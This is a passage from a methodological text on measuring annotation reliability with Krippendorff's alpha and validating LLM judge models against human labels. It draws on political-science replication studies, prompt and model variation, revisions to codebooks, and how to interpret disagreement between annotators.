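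The team varied the number and kind of errors the annotators made. Some errors were random, some followed biases that differed between annotators, and some followed a bias that all the annotators shared. Across 63,000 simulations, the team compared alpha with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that belong to the category with the share of documents in the category that are flagged.

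They concluded that an alpha of at least 0.8 is desirable for satisfactory predictions. At any given alpha, individual biases that cancelled out did less damage than random errors, while shared biases lowered the true F1 score throughout. Alpha can't detect a shared bias, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with one another.

The simulation also shows that keeping only the items on which every annotator agreed can inflate measured performance, because it removes hard cases from the test data as well as the training data. With a shared bias and an alpha of 0.4, the observed F1 score was on average 0.15 to 0.2 above the true score, and in the worst cases 0.5 above it. Giving each document to one annotator, or taking a majority vote, led to slight underestimates instead. A developer who validates a judge model only on replies that all the human annotators labelled alike risks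 the same kind of overestimate.

This supports 0.8 as a reasonable target for one kind of task. The simulated labels had two categories, and the target category made up at least one in five labels, so the result may not hold for harms found in one reply in a thousand. It also may not hold for a large language model trained on preference labels, which is very different from the simple classifier in the study.

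An earlier simulation by Reidsma and Carletta gives a reason to doubt any single threshold. They created 3,000 items with known labels, added errors, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. They tested it on the remaining 1,000, once against the labels with errors and once against the true ones. When the errors were random, the network did better against the true labels, even at low reliability, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn.

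The outcome changed when the simulated annotators overused one label. The network learned to overuse it too, and these errors were scored as correct when the test labels contained the same mistakes. If the true labels were only weakly related to the feature given to the network, its score could be too high even when kappa was above 0.8. Annotators who call every blunt reply harmful could cause the same problem in harm labels.

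Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's on the disputed items alone. If it does, the disagreements contain a pattern that a model could learn. The test may miss other patterns, particularly when few items have more than one label. It can't work with only two label options, because when one annotator labels a disputed item "harmful", the other has always labeled it "safe". A developer would instead have to compare the direction of the disagreements, or the kinds of reply involved.

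### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Krippendorff separates three things that people may mean when they call labels reliable:

- Stability is how far one annotator gives the same labels when labelling the same items again.
- Reproducibility is agreement between independent annotators, which is what all the alphas above measure.
- Accuracy is how far the labels match a trusted standard.

He ranks evidence of accuracy highest and evidence of stability lowest. Measuring accuracy requires a trusted standard, which most projects either lack or have only for a small sample, so they usually measure reproducibility instead.

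Developers sometimes run a judge model several times on the same items and report how often its labels match. This resembles asking one person to label everything again, so it measures only stability. Megahed and colleagues ran 14 models five times each on 1,350 financial news articles. The models gave the same label all five times for 90 to 98 per cent of the articles. Their accuracy against a news provider's labels was 0.76 to 0.88, but they did no better than chance at predicting how the market moved. The team attributes this to the difficulty of predicting the market, not to the models. Even so, the repeated runs alone would not have shown that the models did well on one task and failed at the other.

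Labels can also be stable because of the model's settings. At a temperature of zero, a model returns its most probable label instead of sampling from several. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked GPT-4o 100 times which of two business plans was better. The probability it gave to plan A varied between 0.68 and 0.92, and it varied by a similar amount at a temperature of zero. Plan A was the most probable answer every time, so a researcher who recorded only that answer would have missed the variation.

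### Checking a judge model across prompts and across models

A better check is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, calls the result inter-prompt reliability. For two prompts $p_i$ and $p_j$ applied to $N$ items, the agreement rate is

$$\mathrm{PAR}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[p_i(x) = p_j(x)\big]$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the label that prompt $p_i$ produces for item $x$. Averaging over all pairs of prompts gives an overall score. The rate is raw agreement, so it has the same weakness with rare labels. A developer can treat the prompts as annotators and calculate alpha instead.

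Liu wrote 20 versions of a prompt for sorting 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a person, a place or a number, and ran them at temperature zero. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.81 depending on the wording. The best version began "Examine the meaning of the question", while the worst contained "what kind of answer are they expecting". With a small Llama model, accuracy ranged from 0.39 to 0.76.

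Taking a majority vote across prompts made the labels more consistent. With GPT-4o mini, average agreement rose from 0.71 for single prompts to about 0.95 for votes across ten prompts. But voting can't remove an error that most of the prompts produce. Liu found a possible example when the same models rated the truth of 1,200 political statements on a six-point scale. They chose the exact rating only about 30 per cent of the time, and Liu describes their mistakes as stubbornly consistent.

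That description is too strong. Liu based it on how little the level of agreement varied between pairs of prompts, even though any two prompts produced different ratings for 29 to 54 per cent of the statements. The ratings were consistent only in the looser sense that they usually differed by a small amount. Liu also wrote all the prompts alone and tested only two small models, so the size of the effect may be different for current judge models.

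Changes to a prompt that ought to be irrelevant can affect the result even more than phrasing does. Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge which business plan would succeed, and found that having it answer "as the founder" instead of "as an investor" moved the result by 16 percentage points. Naming a famous investor as a backer of one of the plans, instead of an unknown one, moved it by about 13 points. A codebook for human annotators would normally leave such details out, but in a prompt they can change what is measured.

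Rewording the prompt still tests only one model, whose training may have given it a bias that appears under every prompt. Running the same codebook through different models comes closer to using independent annotators. Camuffo and colleagues had six models from 2024 and 2025 compare the same two plans 20 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose plan A every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose plan B 85 per cent of the time, so a study that used only one model could have favoured either plan, depending on the model.

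They also report an average kappa of 0.026 between models. This near-zero figure is weak evidence that the models disagree, as they partly acknowledge, because every comparison used the same pair of plans. Kappa and alpha measure whether annotators distinguish between items in the same way, and here there was only one item. Two models that each chose plan A 85 per cent of the time would agree in about 75 per cent of runs and still have an expected kappa of zero. A developer needs many different items to measure agreement between judge models.

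Camuffo and colleagues combine the three checks in a "variance-aware" protocol. For a single label per item, they recommend three to five wordings of the prompt, 20 runs of each, and two models from different families, which makes 120 to 200 labels per item. The minimum version, with three wordings, ten runs and one model, needs 30. The full version would be expensive for a whole dataset, but on a sample of 500 replies it takes 60,000 to 100,000 short calls. Once the developer has fixed the rules for combining labels, a single run can label the rest of the dataset.

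Under the rules, the developer takes a majority vote over the runs for each prompt, then over the prompts for each model, then over the models. If kappa between models is below 0.6, the team suggests weighting each model's labels by a statistical estimate of its reliability. They also advise recording the exact model version and keeping a fixed set of items to relabel whenever the provider changes the model. Otherwise the developer may mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system under test.

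Disagreement between runs of the same model suggests that a case is borderline for that model, and disagreement between wordings of the prompt often points to something the codebook leaves open. Disagreement between models may mean that one of them is biased or that the concept is unclear. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who have never met, because the models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

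### Why high reliability does not prove validity

Replacing a difficult judgment with an easy one can raise alpha. For example, annotators might reach an alpha of only 0.5 when they decide whether medical replies are dangerous. If the developer rewrites the codebook so that a reply counts as dangerous when it states a dose in milligrams, anyone can apply the rule, and alpha rises to 1.

Suppose that 30 of 100 replies state a dose, and that six of these are dangerous. Another four dangerous replies state no dose, for example because they tell the user to stop a drug at once. The labels are perfectly reproducible, but 24 of the 30 "harmful" labels are wrong, and four of the ten dangerous replies are not labeled harmful. A judge model that followed the same rule exactly would agree perfectly with the human annotators.

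More tests against the same labels won't expose the problem. Oschatz and colleagues point out that training and test data usually come from the same labelled sample, so a classifier can earn a high F1 score by reproducing the annotators' mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires evidence from outside the labelling process. For medical advice, the developer could give pharmacists a random sample of the replies labelled safe, but not the codebook, and ask which replies they would not want a patient to follow.

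## What happened when models re-coded political science and communication data

Some social scientists who compared machine labels with the original labels from published studies conclude that models label better than experts. Others conclude that models agree too poorly with the original labels to be trusted. Much of this disagreement comes from which original labels they used and how those labels were made.

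### Early claims and early doubts

The 2023 paper by Gilardi and colleagues was one of the first of these comparisons, and it encouraged Google's researchers to try machine preference labels. Haman's *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) reviews the field and summarises their results. On four datasets, ChatGPT labelled relevance, stance, topic and framing better than crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost per item. Törnberg then found that GPT-4 was more accurate and more reliable than both experts and crowd workers on political Twitter messages.

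Reiss raised doubts just as early, finding in 2023 that a model's labels could change between identical runs or after a small change in the prompt, sometimes enough to push reliability below the usual thresholds. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) replicated 27 labelling tasks from 11 non-public datasets, because a model may have seen a public dataset's texts and labels in training and may score well from memory. They argue that good performance on some tasks doesn't guarantee it on others, so researchers need human labels for each new task.

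Later comparisons support that caution. In Haman's review, models matched or beat people on many structured tasks but did poorly on specialised legal reasoning and in languages with little training data.

### Two replications with opposite conclusions

Two teams have since tried to settle the question by re-labelling texts from 14 political science studies each.

Eddie Yang, Zoey Wang, Carl Zhou and Yaosheng Xu compared labels from 15 models with the original labels, which came from people or from supervised models (classifiers that learn from labelled examples). In a public thread on the results, Yang (2025) described agreement with the original labels as "pretty low" and agreement among the models as only moderate. A third-party summary of the paper, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*, gives an alpha of 0.12 to 0.41 with the original labels and 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. The labels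 often differed enough to change the original studies' conclusions.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They drew 100 random texts from each of their 14 studies and chose one yes-or-no question per study, such as whether a speech at the United Nations presents climate change as a security threat. The three authors, all doctoral students in political science, answered the question for every text, as did 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026. Both used the same codebook, and the authors didn't discuss difficult cases. They then compared the models' labels with their own rather than with the original ones.

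The table shows how far the three people agreed, and how each original study had labelled its texts.

| Concept | Texts | Source of the original labels | Human alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages from an election experiment | Human coders | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | Survey answers about climate action | Topic model | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | Existing categories | 0.73 | 88% |
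| Finance | European Parliament summaries | Topic model | 0.64 | 86% |
| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | Dictionary | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate security | United Nations speeches | Topic model | 0.43 | 87% |
| Gun control | Editorials and letters to newspapers | Topic model | 0.41 | 72% |
| Western dysfunction | Descriptions of state-media videos | Topic model | 0.39 | 89% |
| Fund allocation | Indian village assemblies | Topic model | 0.38 | 85% |
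| Commercial issues | Interviews with US diplomats | Supervised model | 0.37 | 90% |
| Art of rulership | Medieval advice to rulers | Topic model | 0.36 | 75% |
| Adversary's domestic politics | Advice to US leaders in Cold War crises | Supervised model | 0.27 | 64% |
| Smoking ban enforcement | Newspaper paragraphs | Topic model | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | Supervised model | −0.02 | 53% |

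In the top seven tasks, the average alpha among the three people was 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the bottom seven, the human average was 0.28, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other when the people make unrelated mistakes. For example, if two people each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, they will agree with each other on 68 per cent of them, while a model that was always right would agree with each person on 80 per cent.

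"About as well" is a loose description of the top seven tasks, where the weakest of these models fell 0.14 short of the human average. The human standard was also low, with only three of the 14 tasks reaching an alpha of 0.667, the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions. On emotive rhetoric, the three people agreed no more often than expected by chance, so matching them would not show that a model codes well.

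### Why the results differ

The most important difference is the source of the reference labels. Only one of the 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated took its labels directly from human coders (see the table). Eight used topic models, which sort texts by the words that tend to occur together. A topic that a researcher has named "fund allocation" will include some speeches that use words about money without discussing who receives it. A model that reads those speeches correctly will disagree with the original label. Yang's team worked with a different set of studies, but some of its reference labels also came from classifiers. Low agreement with such labels may be due more to the classifier's errors than to the language model's.

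Training also matters, because coders who have worked together know things that the codebook leaves out. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a study of how European leaders claim credit for decisions at EU summits. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and changes to the codebook. When Yang's team had independent coders apply the published codebook, the alpha was only about 0.43. A model with an alpha of 0.45 would look poor beside the original coders but adequate beside the independent ones. The three doctoral students who coded for Yang's team had no training or trial round, and the team acknowledges that trained coders would probably have agreed more often. Their study therefore compares models with careful people who are new to a codebook, not with experienced coders.

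The codebooks were also unusually brief. Few of the original studies had published theirs, so the team used GPT-5.5 to draft new ones from the articles and then corrected the drafts. The prompt limited each definition and rule to ten words. For climate security, the codebook said "Climate change is framed as an international security threat." Such short rules leave a lot open to interpretation, which would lower agreement among human coders and make that level of agreement easier for a model to match.

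To check this, Nakamura and colleagues repeated the exercise on three datasets with detailed codebooks and labels from the original coders:

- For sentences from British party manifestos, which coders sorted into economic policy, social policy or neither, the original experts had an average alpha of 0.45 with one another. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached about 0.44 with those experts.
- For nostalgia in European manifestos, the original coders reached 0.56 with one another. GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with them and the open model Gemma 3-27B reached 0.57.
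- For reports of political violence in Pakistan, which have 12 categories, GPT-5.5 reached 0.64 with the original labels and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.67. The three doctoral students averaged only 0.46.

The better models still did well with detailed codebooks and original human labels, although weaker models sometimes did worse. This result is the strongest evidence in the study, because neither the brief codebooks nor the authors' own labels can explain it. The Pakistan result needs more caution because that dataset has been public for years. The models may have seen it in training, a problem Pangakis and Wolken tried to avoid.

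Newer models don't fully explain the conflict. Nakamura and colleagues tested some that didn't exist when Yang reported in October 2025, but their results for the 14 main tasks include small models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose results also fell within the ranges given above.

100 texts are too few to measure alpha precisely when a label is rare. Four of the 14 tasks had fewer than 14 per cent "yes" labels, so their individual alphas are rough estimates. The averages over seven tasks are more dependable.

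The two projects' figures conflict less than their conclusions. The alphas from Yang's team overlap with those for the harder half of the tasks in the other study, and in both projects most of the alphas between models and people are below 0.667. The teams differ mainly over what a low alpha means. A developer can investigate the cause of one by giving the codebook to people who had no part in the original labelling. Suppose a judge model disagrees with harm labels from a team that met every week to settle hard cases. If two new people with only the written policy disagree with those labels just as often, the policy document is incomplete, and a different model is unlikely to help much. The problem is with the model if the new people match the old labels and it doesn't.

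### Texts that divide both people and models

Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed with people more often on texts that also divided people, which suggests that the disagreements weren't all due to the models' own mistakes. For each text, the team set aside one person's label and checked whether the other two people agreed. In the seven tasks with higher human reliability, the average model matched the set-aside label on about 89 per cent of texts where the other two people agreed, and on 66 per cent where they didn't. In the other seven tasks, the figures were 81 and 65 per cent.

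With only two possible labels, when two of the three people disagree, the third person's label is always the majority label. The 66 per cent therefore means that models chose the majority label on about two-thirds of the texts people disagreed on, compared with the half expected from guessing.

The team also measured how far the models disagreed with one another, using

$$G_i = 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the 13 models that answered "yes" for text $i$. This is the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, will differ. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable tasks it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three people agreed and 0.250 on texts where they didn't. In the less reliable ones it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. Yang reports a similar pattern across tasks: where models agree more with one another, they also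 tend to agree more with the original labels.

A developer could use disagreement among the models to decide which items people should review. Nakamura and colleagues recommend doing so while testing a codebook, and also use the disagreement to put statistical bounds on later results. But even on texts that divided people, the models on average leaned heavily towards one answer. Their score of 0.26 is what 13 models produce when they split 11 to 2. If reviewers saw only the items that divided the models, they would miss some that divide people.

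Some disagreements between models and human coders come from the model's errors rather than from a hard text. Haman cites a 2026 study by Goodall and colleagues in which models labelled hundreds of ethnographic excerpts. The models fell far short of the accuracy needed for automation, even on features where human coders agreed strongly.

### What a clearer codebook changes

If vague rules cause disagreement, better rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one of their weakest tasks, in which coders judged whether advice to US leaders during a Cold War crisis concerned the adversary's domestic politics. They wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, more explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The three people and 13 models then relabelled the same 100 texts.

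Agreement among the three people, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with them, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because they couldn't apply the longer instructions consistently.

Part of the human improvement may have come from practice, since the people who labelled the texts had already seen them once and had also written the new rules. The models had no memory of the first round, so their better agreement is more convincing evidence that the written instructions had improved. Alpha could also have risen because the new rules replaced a hard concept with an easier one. This is somewhat less likely because, under the new codebook, the authors disagreed with the original human label about as often as they disagreed with one another. However, the experiment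 covers only one task and no new texts, so the revised rules may suit those 100 texts better than others.

Tai and Li avoided this last problem by revising codebooks on one set of texts and testing them on another. They had Llama-3.3-70B label a development sample and looked for categories with unusually many errors. For each pattern of errors, they read five to ten of the texts to find the cause. If the codebook clearly supported the reference label, they attributed the errors to the model. If it clearly supported the model's answer, or if similar texts had different reference labels, they attributed the errors to the reference labels. They revised the codebook only when the same gap or contradiction appeared in most of the texts. If closing a gap would have required a new decision about the concept, they left it to subject experts.

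One of their codebooks was the 12-category scheme for political violence in Pakistan. The weakest category was "Other", which the codebook defined mostly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere. The rule for "Assassination" also covered bodies found with bullet wounds, even if nothing showed that the killer had chosen that particular victim. Tai and Li stated when to use "Other" and added a condition about deliberate targeting to "Assassination".

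On 1,045 new texts, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. "Riot" rose from 0.73 to 0.77, although its own entry had not changed, because the model labeled fewer riots as "Other". The average over all 12 categories rose only from 0.731 to 0.734, so a developer who tracked only that average would have missed the improvement.

They chose not to revise the rule for government attacks on civilians, even though the model found only 46 per cent of these cases in the development sample. Nearly identical reports of security forces destroying militants' hideouts had different reference labels, so no wording of the rule could have matched them all. Revising the rule to raise the score would have meant fitting it to inconsistent labels.

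Their other codebook, the one for European leaders' claims of credit, had a rule to treat statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as purely descriptive, but elsewhere it allowed credit for future actions. The model applied the first rule too often. Tai and Li clarified that such a statement is descriptive only if it credits nobody in particular. On 321 new texts, F1 for shared credit rose from 0.59 to 0.65, and the average over the four categories rose from 0.65 to 0.68.

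The violence revisions also helped a different model, Gemma-4-31B, but the credit revision didn't produce the same gains. When Tai and Li wrote another rule to fix Gemma's errors, it improved Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average over all categories by 0.035. A codebook that a developer has repeatedly adjusted to suit one judge model may therefore work less well for another. Tai and Li also didn't test the new wording on human coders, so we don't know how well people could apply it.

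Tai and Li also suggest how many new texts such a test needs. Suppose a revision corrects $d$ errors among $n$ texts of one category and causes no new ones. The improvement is $d/n$, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{d}/n$, so it equals about $\sqrt{d}$ standard errors. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires $\sqrt{d}$ to be about 2.8, so the revision must correct about eight errors. If an error affects a proportion $p$ of the category, the test needs about $8/p$ texts, which is 100 if the error affects 8 per cent of harmful replies and 400 if it affects 2 per cent. These numbers are minimums, because real revisions usually cause some new errors.

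### Crowd workers compared with models

Models would often replace crowd workers, so the doctoral students may be the wrong comparison for many projects. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 participants in the United States and assigned each to one task, with about 11 people per codebook. Each participant labelled the ten texts on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. The team disabled copying and pasting and used several bot checks to make it harder for participants to get answers from a chatbot.

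Crowd workers agreed with the doctoral students much less than the models did, in both the more reliable and the less reliable tasks. The team also had five specialists with doctorates label the same texts for the tasks on climate security and World Bank loans. The table shows how often two labels matched.

| Who is compared | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
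|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students with one another | 93% | 60% |
| Crowd workers with one another | 60% | 66% |
| Specialists with models | 90% | 56% |
| Specialists with crowd workers | 68% | 66% |

On the easier texts, the specialists agreed with the models far more often than with the crowd workers. On the harder ones, even the specialists often disagreed with one another. There, the crowd workers agreed with the specialists more than the models did, but each task had only ten such texts, so this may be chance. The team also picked the texts by how much the models agreed, which probably favours the models in the left-hand column.

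These figures compare one worker with one model, but many projects combine the labels of several crowd workers. A 2016 study by the political scientist Kenneth Benoit and colleagues found that combined crowd labels came close to experts' estimates of where British parties stood. The new results are good evidence for replacing a single, untrained crowd worker with a capable model, but not for replacing a group of workers whose labels are combined.

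### Choosing a model and a prompt

Even if models can do as well as people on average, a developer has to pick one. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested six open models on four political science tasks, using the same hardware and prompt templates for all. Each task had a different winner:

- Llama 3.1 did best at rating how far speakers in the Council of the EU approved of a proposal.
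- Qwen 3 did best at judging whether speeches made the effects of climate change seem near or distant.
- DeepSeek R1 did best at deciding whether economic news was positive or negative.
- GPT OSS did best at sorting speeches from New Zealand's parliament into eight topics.

Llama 3.1 was also one of the two weakest models on average, so a researcher who chose by overall ranking would have rejected the model that did best on the first task. Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT OSS, which had the fewest parameters, tied with Qwen 3 for the best overall result. Within the DeepSeek R1 family, the version with 8 billion parameters did better than the one with 70 billion.

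The tasks differed in how their reference labels were made, which also affects the scores. For economic news, at least seven crowd workers rated each article segment from 1 to 9, and the original researchers dropped segments with an average rating of 5, which removed many of the ambiguous cases. The simulation by Oschatz and colleagues suggests that a model tested only on the remaining texts may score higher than it would in use.

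McLaren and colleagues also compared a plain prompt with one that added an instruction to act as an expert political scientist and one that added an instruction to reason step by step. Each addition sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Yang reports that changing the prompt format had a small effect and that worked examples brought only marginal gains. Nakamura and colleagues found that explicit classification rules mattered more than techniques such as assigning the model a role.

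This seems to contradict Liu, who found that rewording a prompt could greatly change a small model's accuracy. Small models may be more sensitive to wording, as Yang also observed. The texts may also explain the difference. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, small prompt changes altered labels mainly on texts that divided people, so a dataset with many such texts would be more sensitive to the prompt. If rewording a prompt changes many labels, a developer has reason to reread the codebook before looking for better wording.

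Six models, three prompt styles and the choice to include examples or not make 36 possible set-ups. If a researcher tries all of them on one human-labelled sample and reports the best score, part of that score will be luck. McLaren and colleagues therefore advise fixing the instructions before comparing models, and treating any later change to the prompt as tuning. Anyone who tunes the prompt should test the final version on a separate human-labelled sample. The team also notes that smaller classifiers such as BERT, which researchers train on labelled examples of a single task, still do better than generative models on many labelling tasks. The cheapest option may therefore be to have people label a training set for such a classifier.

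### Estimating party positions

The most favourable results come from a different kind of task. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues had models read a whole party manifesto, summarise its content on an issue such as immigration, and then place the party on a scale. Across six policy areas, the models' scores typically correlated at between 0.87 and 0.92 with surveys in which experts rated the same parties. Benoit and colleagues describe this as close to the correlation expected between two separate expert surveys. When they repeated the analysis three months later with the same models, the new scores correlated at more than 0.95 with the old ones. Open models gave similar results.

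These figures are much higher than an alpha of 0.4, but they are correlations and can't be compared with it directly. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and is unaffected by any constant difference between them. If experts place three parties at 1, 3 and 5 and a model places them at 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is 1 even though every model score is two points too high. Alpha would be lower because it takes that difference into account.

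A score for a whole manifesto also draws on hundreds of sentences, so misreading one matters little. Experts who sorted individual sentences from the British manifestos had an alpha of only about 0.45 with one another, yet the party positions that researchers had estimated from the same collection matched well between experts and crowds. A developer could rely on the same effect to compare how cautious two chatbots are, but not to decide which individual replies to block.

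The models differed from the experts on decentralisation, or how much power regional and local government should have. Benoit and colleagues attribute this to parties leaving unpopular positions out of their manifestos. The experts could draw on everything they knew about a party, while the models had only the document. If that explanation is right, the models may have read the manifestos correctly, and the expert surveys were the wrong reference for what the manifestos said. The same problem can arise when a developer compares a judge model that sees one chatbot reply with a human reviewer who has seen the whole conversation.

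### Explicit and hidden meaning

Communication researchers distinguish manifest content, which a text states openly, from latent content, which the reader has to infer. An article's topic is usually manifest, while sarcasm is latent. Models tend to do better on manifest content. The third-party summary of the paper by Yang's team reports high agreement where the text gives explicit evidence and low agreement where the label requires inference.

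People show much the same pattern. In the table of 14 tasks, the three doctoral students agreed well on taxes and fiscal policy, less well on moral rhetoric, and not at all on emotive rhetoric. The distinction doesn't explain everything, since the enforcement of smoking bans sounds like an explicit topic but alpha was only 0.22. A newspaper paragraph can mention a fine in passing, and the codebook has to specify whether that counts as enforcement.

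Haman reports much higher agreement on a task that includes latent content. His benchmark, ContentBench, contains 1,000 short posts about academic research, each labelled as praise, critique, sarcasm, a question or a procedural remark. Of the 59 models he tested, the best low-cost ones agreed with these reference labels on about 97 to 99 per cent of posts, and several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. Small models that run on a user's own computer did much worse on sarcasm. Llama 3.2 3B correctly labelled only 4 per cent of the hardest sarcastic posts.

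However, these reference labels came from models. Haman used synthetic posts and kept only those that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all labelled the same way, then checked the labels himself. The result shows that cheap models can reproduce the shared judgment of expensive ones, at least on posts clear enough for the expensive models to agree. Haman acknowledges this and plans further tests that may use human labels. His figures are similar to those Nakamura and colleagues found for the texts on which models agreed most, where models matched the doctoral students 96 per cent of the time. That fell to 58 per cent on the texts where models agreed least. Because Haman left out posts on which the three models disagreed, his benchmark can't show how a model would handle them.

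Other studies in Haman's review used human labels and found less agreement on latent content. Bojić and colleagues found low reliability for sarcasm among both people and models. Kunjar and colleagues found that generative models were consistently worse than human coders at identifying frames, the angles from which news presents an issue. Gielens and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label arguments in debates about social policy. Overall accuracy was high, but precision and recall varied strongly between types of argument. Similar unevenness in harm labels would be easy to miss. A judge model that detected nearly all open threats but few veiled ones could still have a high overall score if most threats in the sample were open.

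Models can also help human coders without replacing them. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* that models are far from replacing experts at linking mentions of the same event. But the experts accepted 60 per cent of the details a model extracted for them, and its help cut their extraction time by 25 per cent.

This kind of help is risky when the labels will later be used to test models. Haman cites an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues in which annotators saw a model's suggestions before labelling subjective items. The suggestions changed which labels people chose, and models then scored better against those labels. A developer can use a judge model's suggestions to speed up ordinary labelling, but the people who produce the reference labels should not see them.

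## Deciding whether disagreement is error or information

Annotators who disagree about an item may have made mistakes, or they may have read it carefully and reached different conclusions. Developers should correct mistakes, but the labels should also record real differences of opinion. Krippendorff's alpha can't separate the two, because a careless label lowers it as much as a considered one. Many projects avoid the question by taking a majority vote. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research published between 2020 and 2025, call the habit of treating disagreement as noise the "consensus trap".

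### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose ten people judge whether a chatbot's reply about stopping an antidepressant is harmful, and six say that it is. The split could have any of these causes:

| Source | Example | Check | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator overlooked the word "not". | Ask the same person again. | Correct or drop the label. |
| Unclear codebook | The rules don't cover replies that give a schedule but no warning. | Revise the codebook and relabel. | Keep the new rule if it captures the concept. |
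| Ambiguous item | "Stop after a few weeks" could mean suddenly or gradually. | Ask experts to adjudicate. | Record both readings or supply more context. |
| Differing values or experience | People who have had withdrawal symptoms see more danger. | Compare groups. | Keep the split. |

An annotator who overlooked a word will usually give a different answer on a second reading, but someone who had no real preference may too, so this check works best on items that nearly everyone else finds clear. If asking again is too expensive, a developer can compare annotators with one another. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) compared crowd workers who labelled how two medical terms in a sentence were related, for example whether a drug treats a disease. They set aside the least clear sentences, then looked for workers who regularly departed from the crowd and didn't generally agree with any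 other worker. They report that their measures were more than 90 per cent effective at finding low-quality workers. Requiring both signs protects people who share an unusual view, because they will agree with each other. But if only one person in the pool holds that view, the method can mistake them for a careless worker.

Revising the codebook can raise agreement a great deal, as Nakamura and colleagues found, but higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better labels. Aroyo and Welty found that increasingly precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, because the guidelines forced annotators into choices they might not think valid. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky had come "here" to get away from the nation's capital counted as evidence that she was located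 in the capital. A developer who tightens a rule should therefore ask annotators whether it has made them give answers they believe are wrong.

Experts can settle some of the remaining cases. If they find a reason for one answer that the other annotators accept, the disagreement was probably a mistake. If they conclude that both answers are sound, the item is ambiguous. One ambiguous medical sentence described the wartime use of DDT against insects that carry typhus, when antibiotics were scarce. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't say so. Experts also make mistakes. In the same project they agreed on only 30 per cent of sentences, and they often marked a relation because they knew it was true, even when the sentence didn't express it. An adjudicator should therefore judge only what the item says and be free to answer "both".

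A developer can test whether values or experience explain a split by comparing agreement within groups and between them. Suppose half the annotators have themselves stopped taking an antidepressant, and 90 per cent of that half call the reply harmful, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The overall figure is still 60 per cent. Two people from the same group will agree 70 per cent of the time on average, but two people from different groups only 34 per cent. If experience made no difference, both figures would be 52 per cent. With few annotators, such a gap may be due to chance, so the developer should shuffle the group memberships many times and count how often a gap at least as large appears.

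An even split overall can hide large differences between groups. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and other indigenous peoples. Overall, 49 per cent supported the privileges and 48 per cent preferred equal treatment. But 73 per cent of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65 per cent of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment.

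Group comparisons should come last. If two groups understand the word "dangerous" differently, a clearer definition may remove a gap that looked like a conflict of values.

### The case for treating disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty argue that disagreement is "not noise but signal". It can show that a sentence is vague, that two categories overlap or that a worker is doing a poor job. For instance, annotators disagreed about whether a sentence linking a contrast agent to a disease described a cause or a side effect. Most experts couldn't tell the two apart in the text either. A single label per sentence would have hidden this fault in the categories.

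They also tested how many labels are needed to see the pattern. With 16 relations to choose from, plus "none" and "other", the distribution of answers over 30 sentences looked the same with 20 workers per sentence as with 30, but different with 10. In further experiments, it stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. The most popular answer was "other", which showed that the list of relations fit the sentences poorly. The number needed probably depends on the task, and a yes-or-no question may need fewer.

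Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) tested whether disagreement is noise around one true answer. Raters read pairs of sentences and used a slider, from definitely false to definitely true, to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After removing unreliable workers, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

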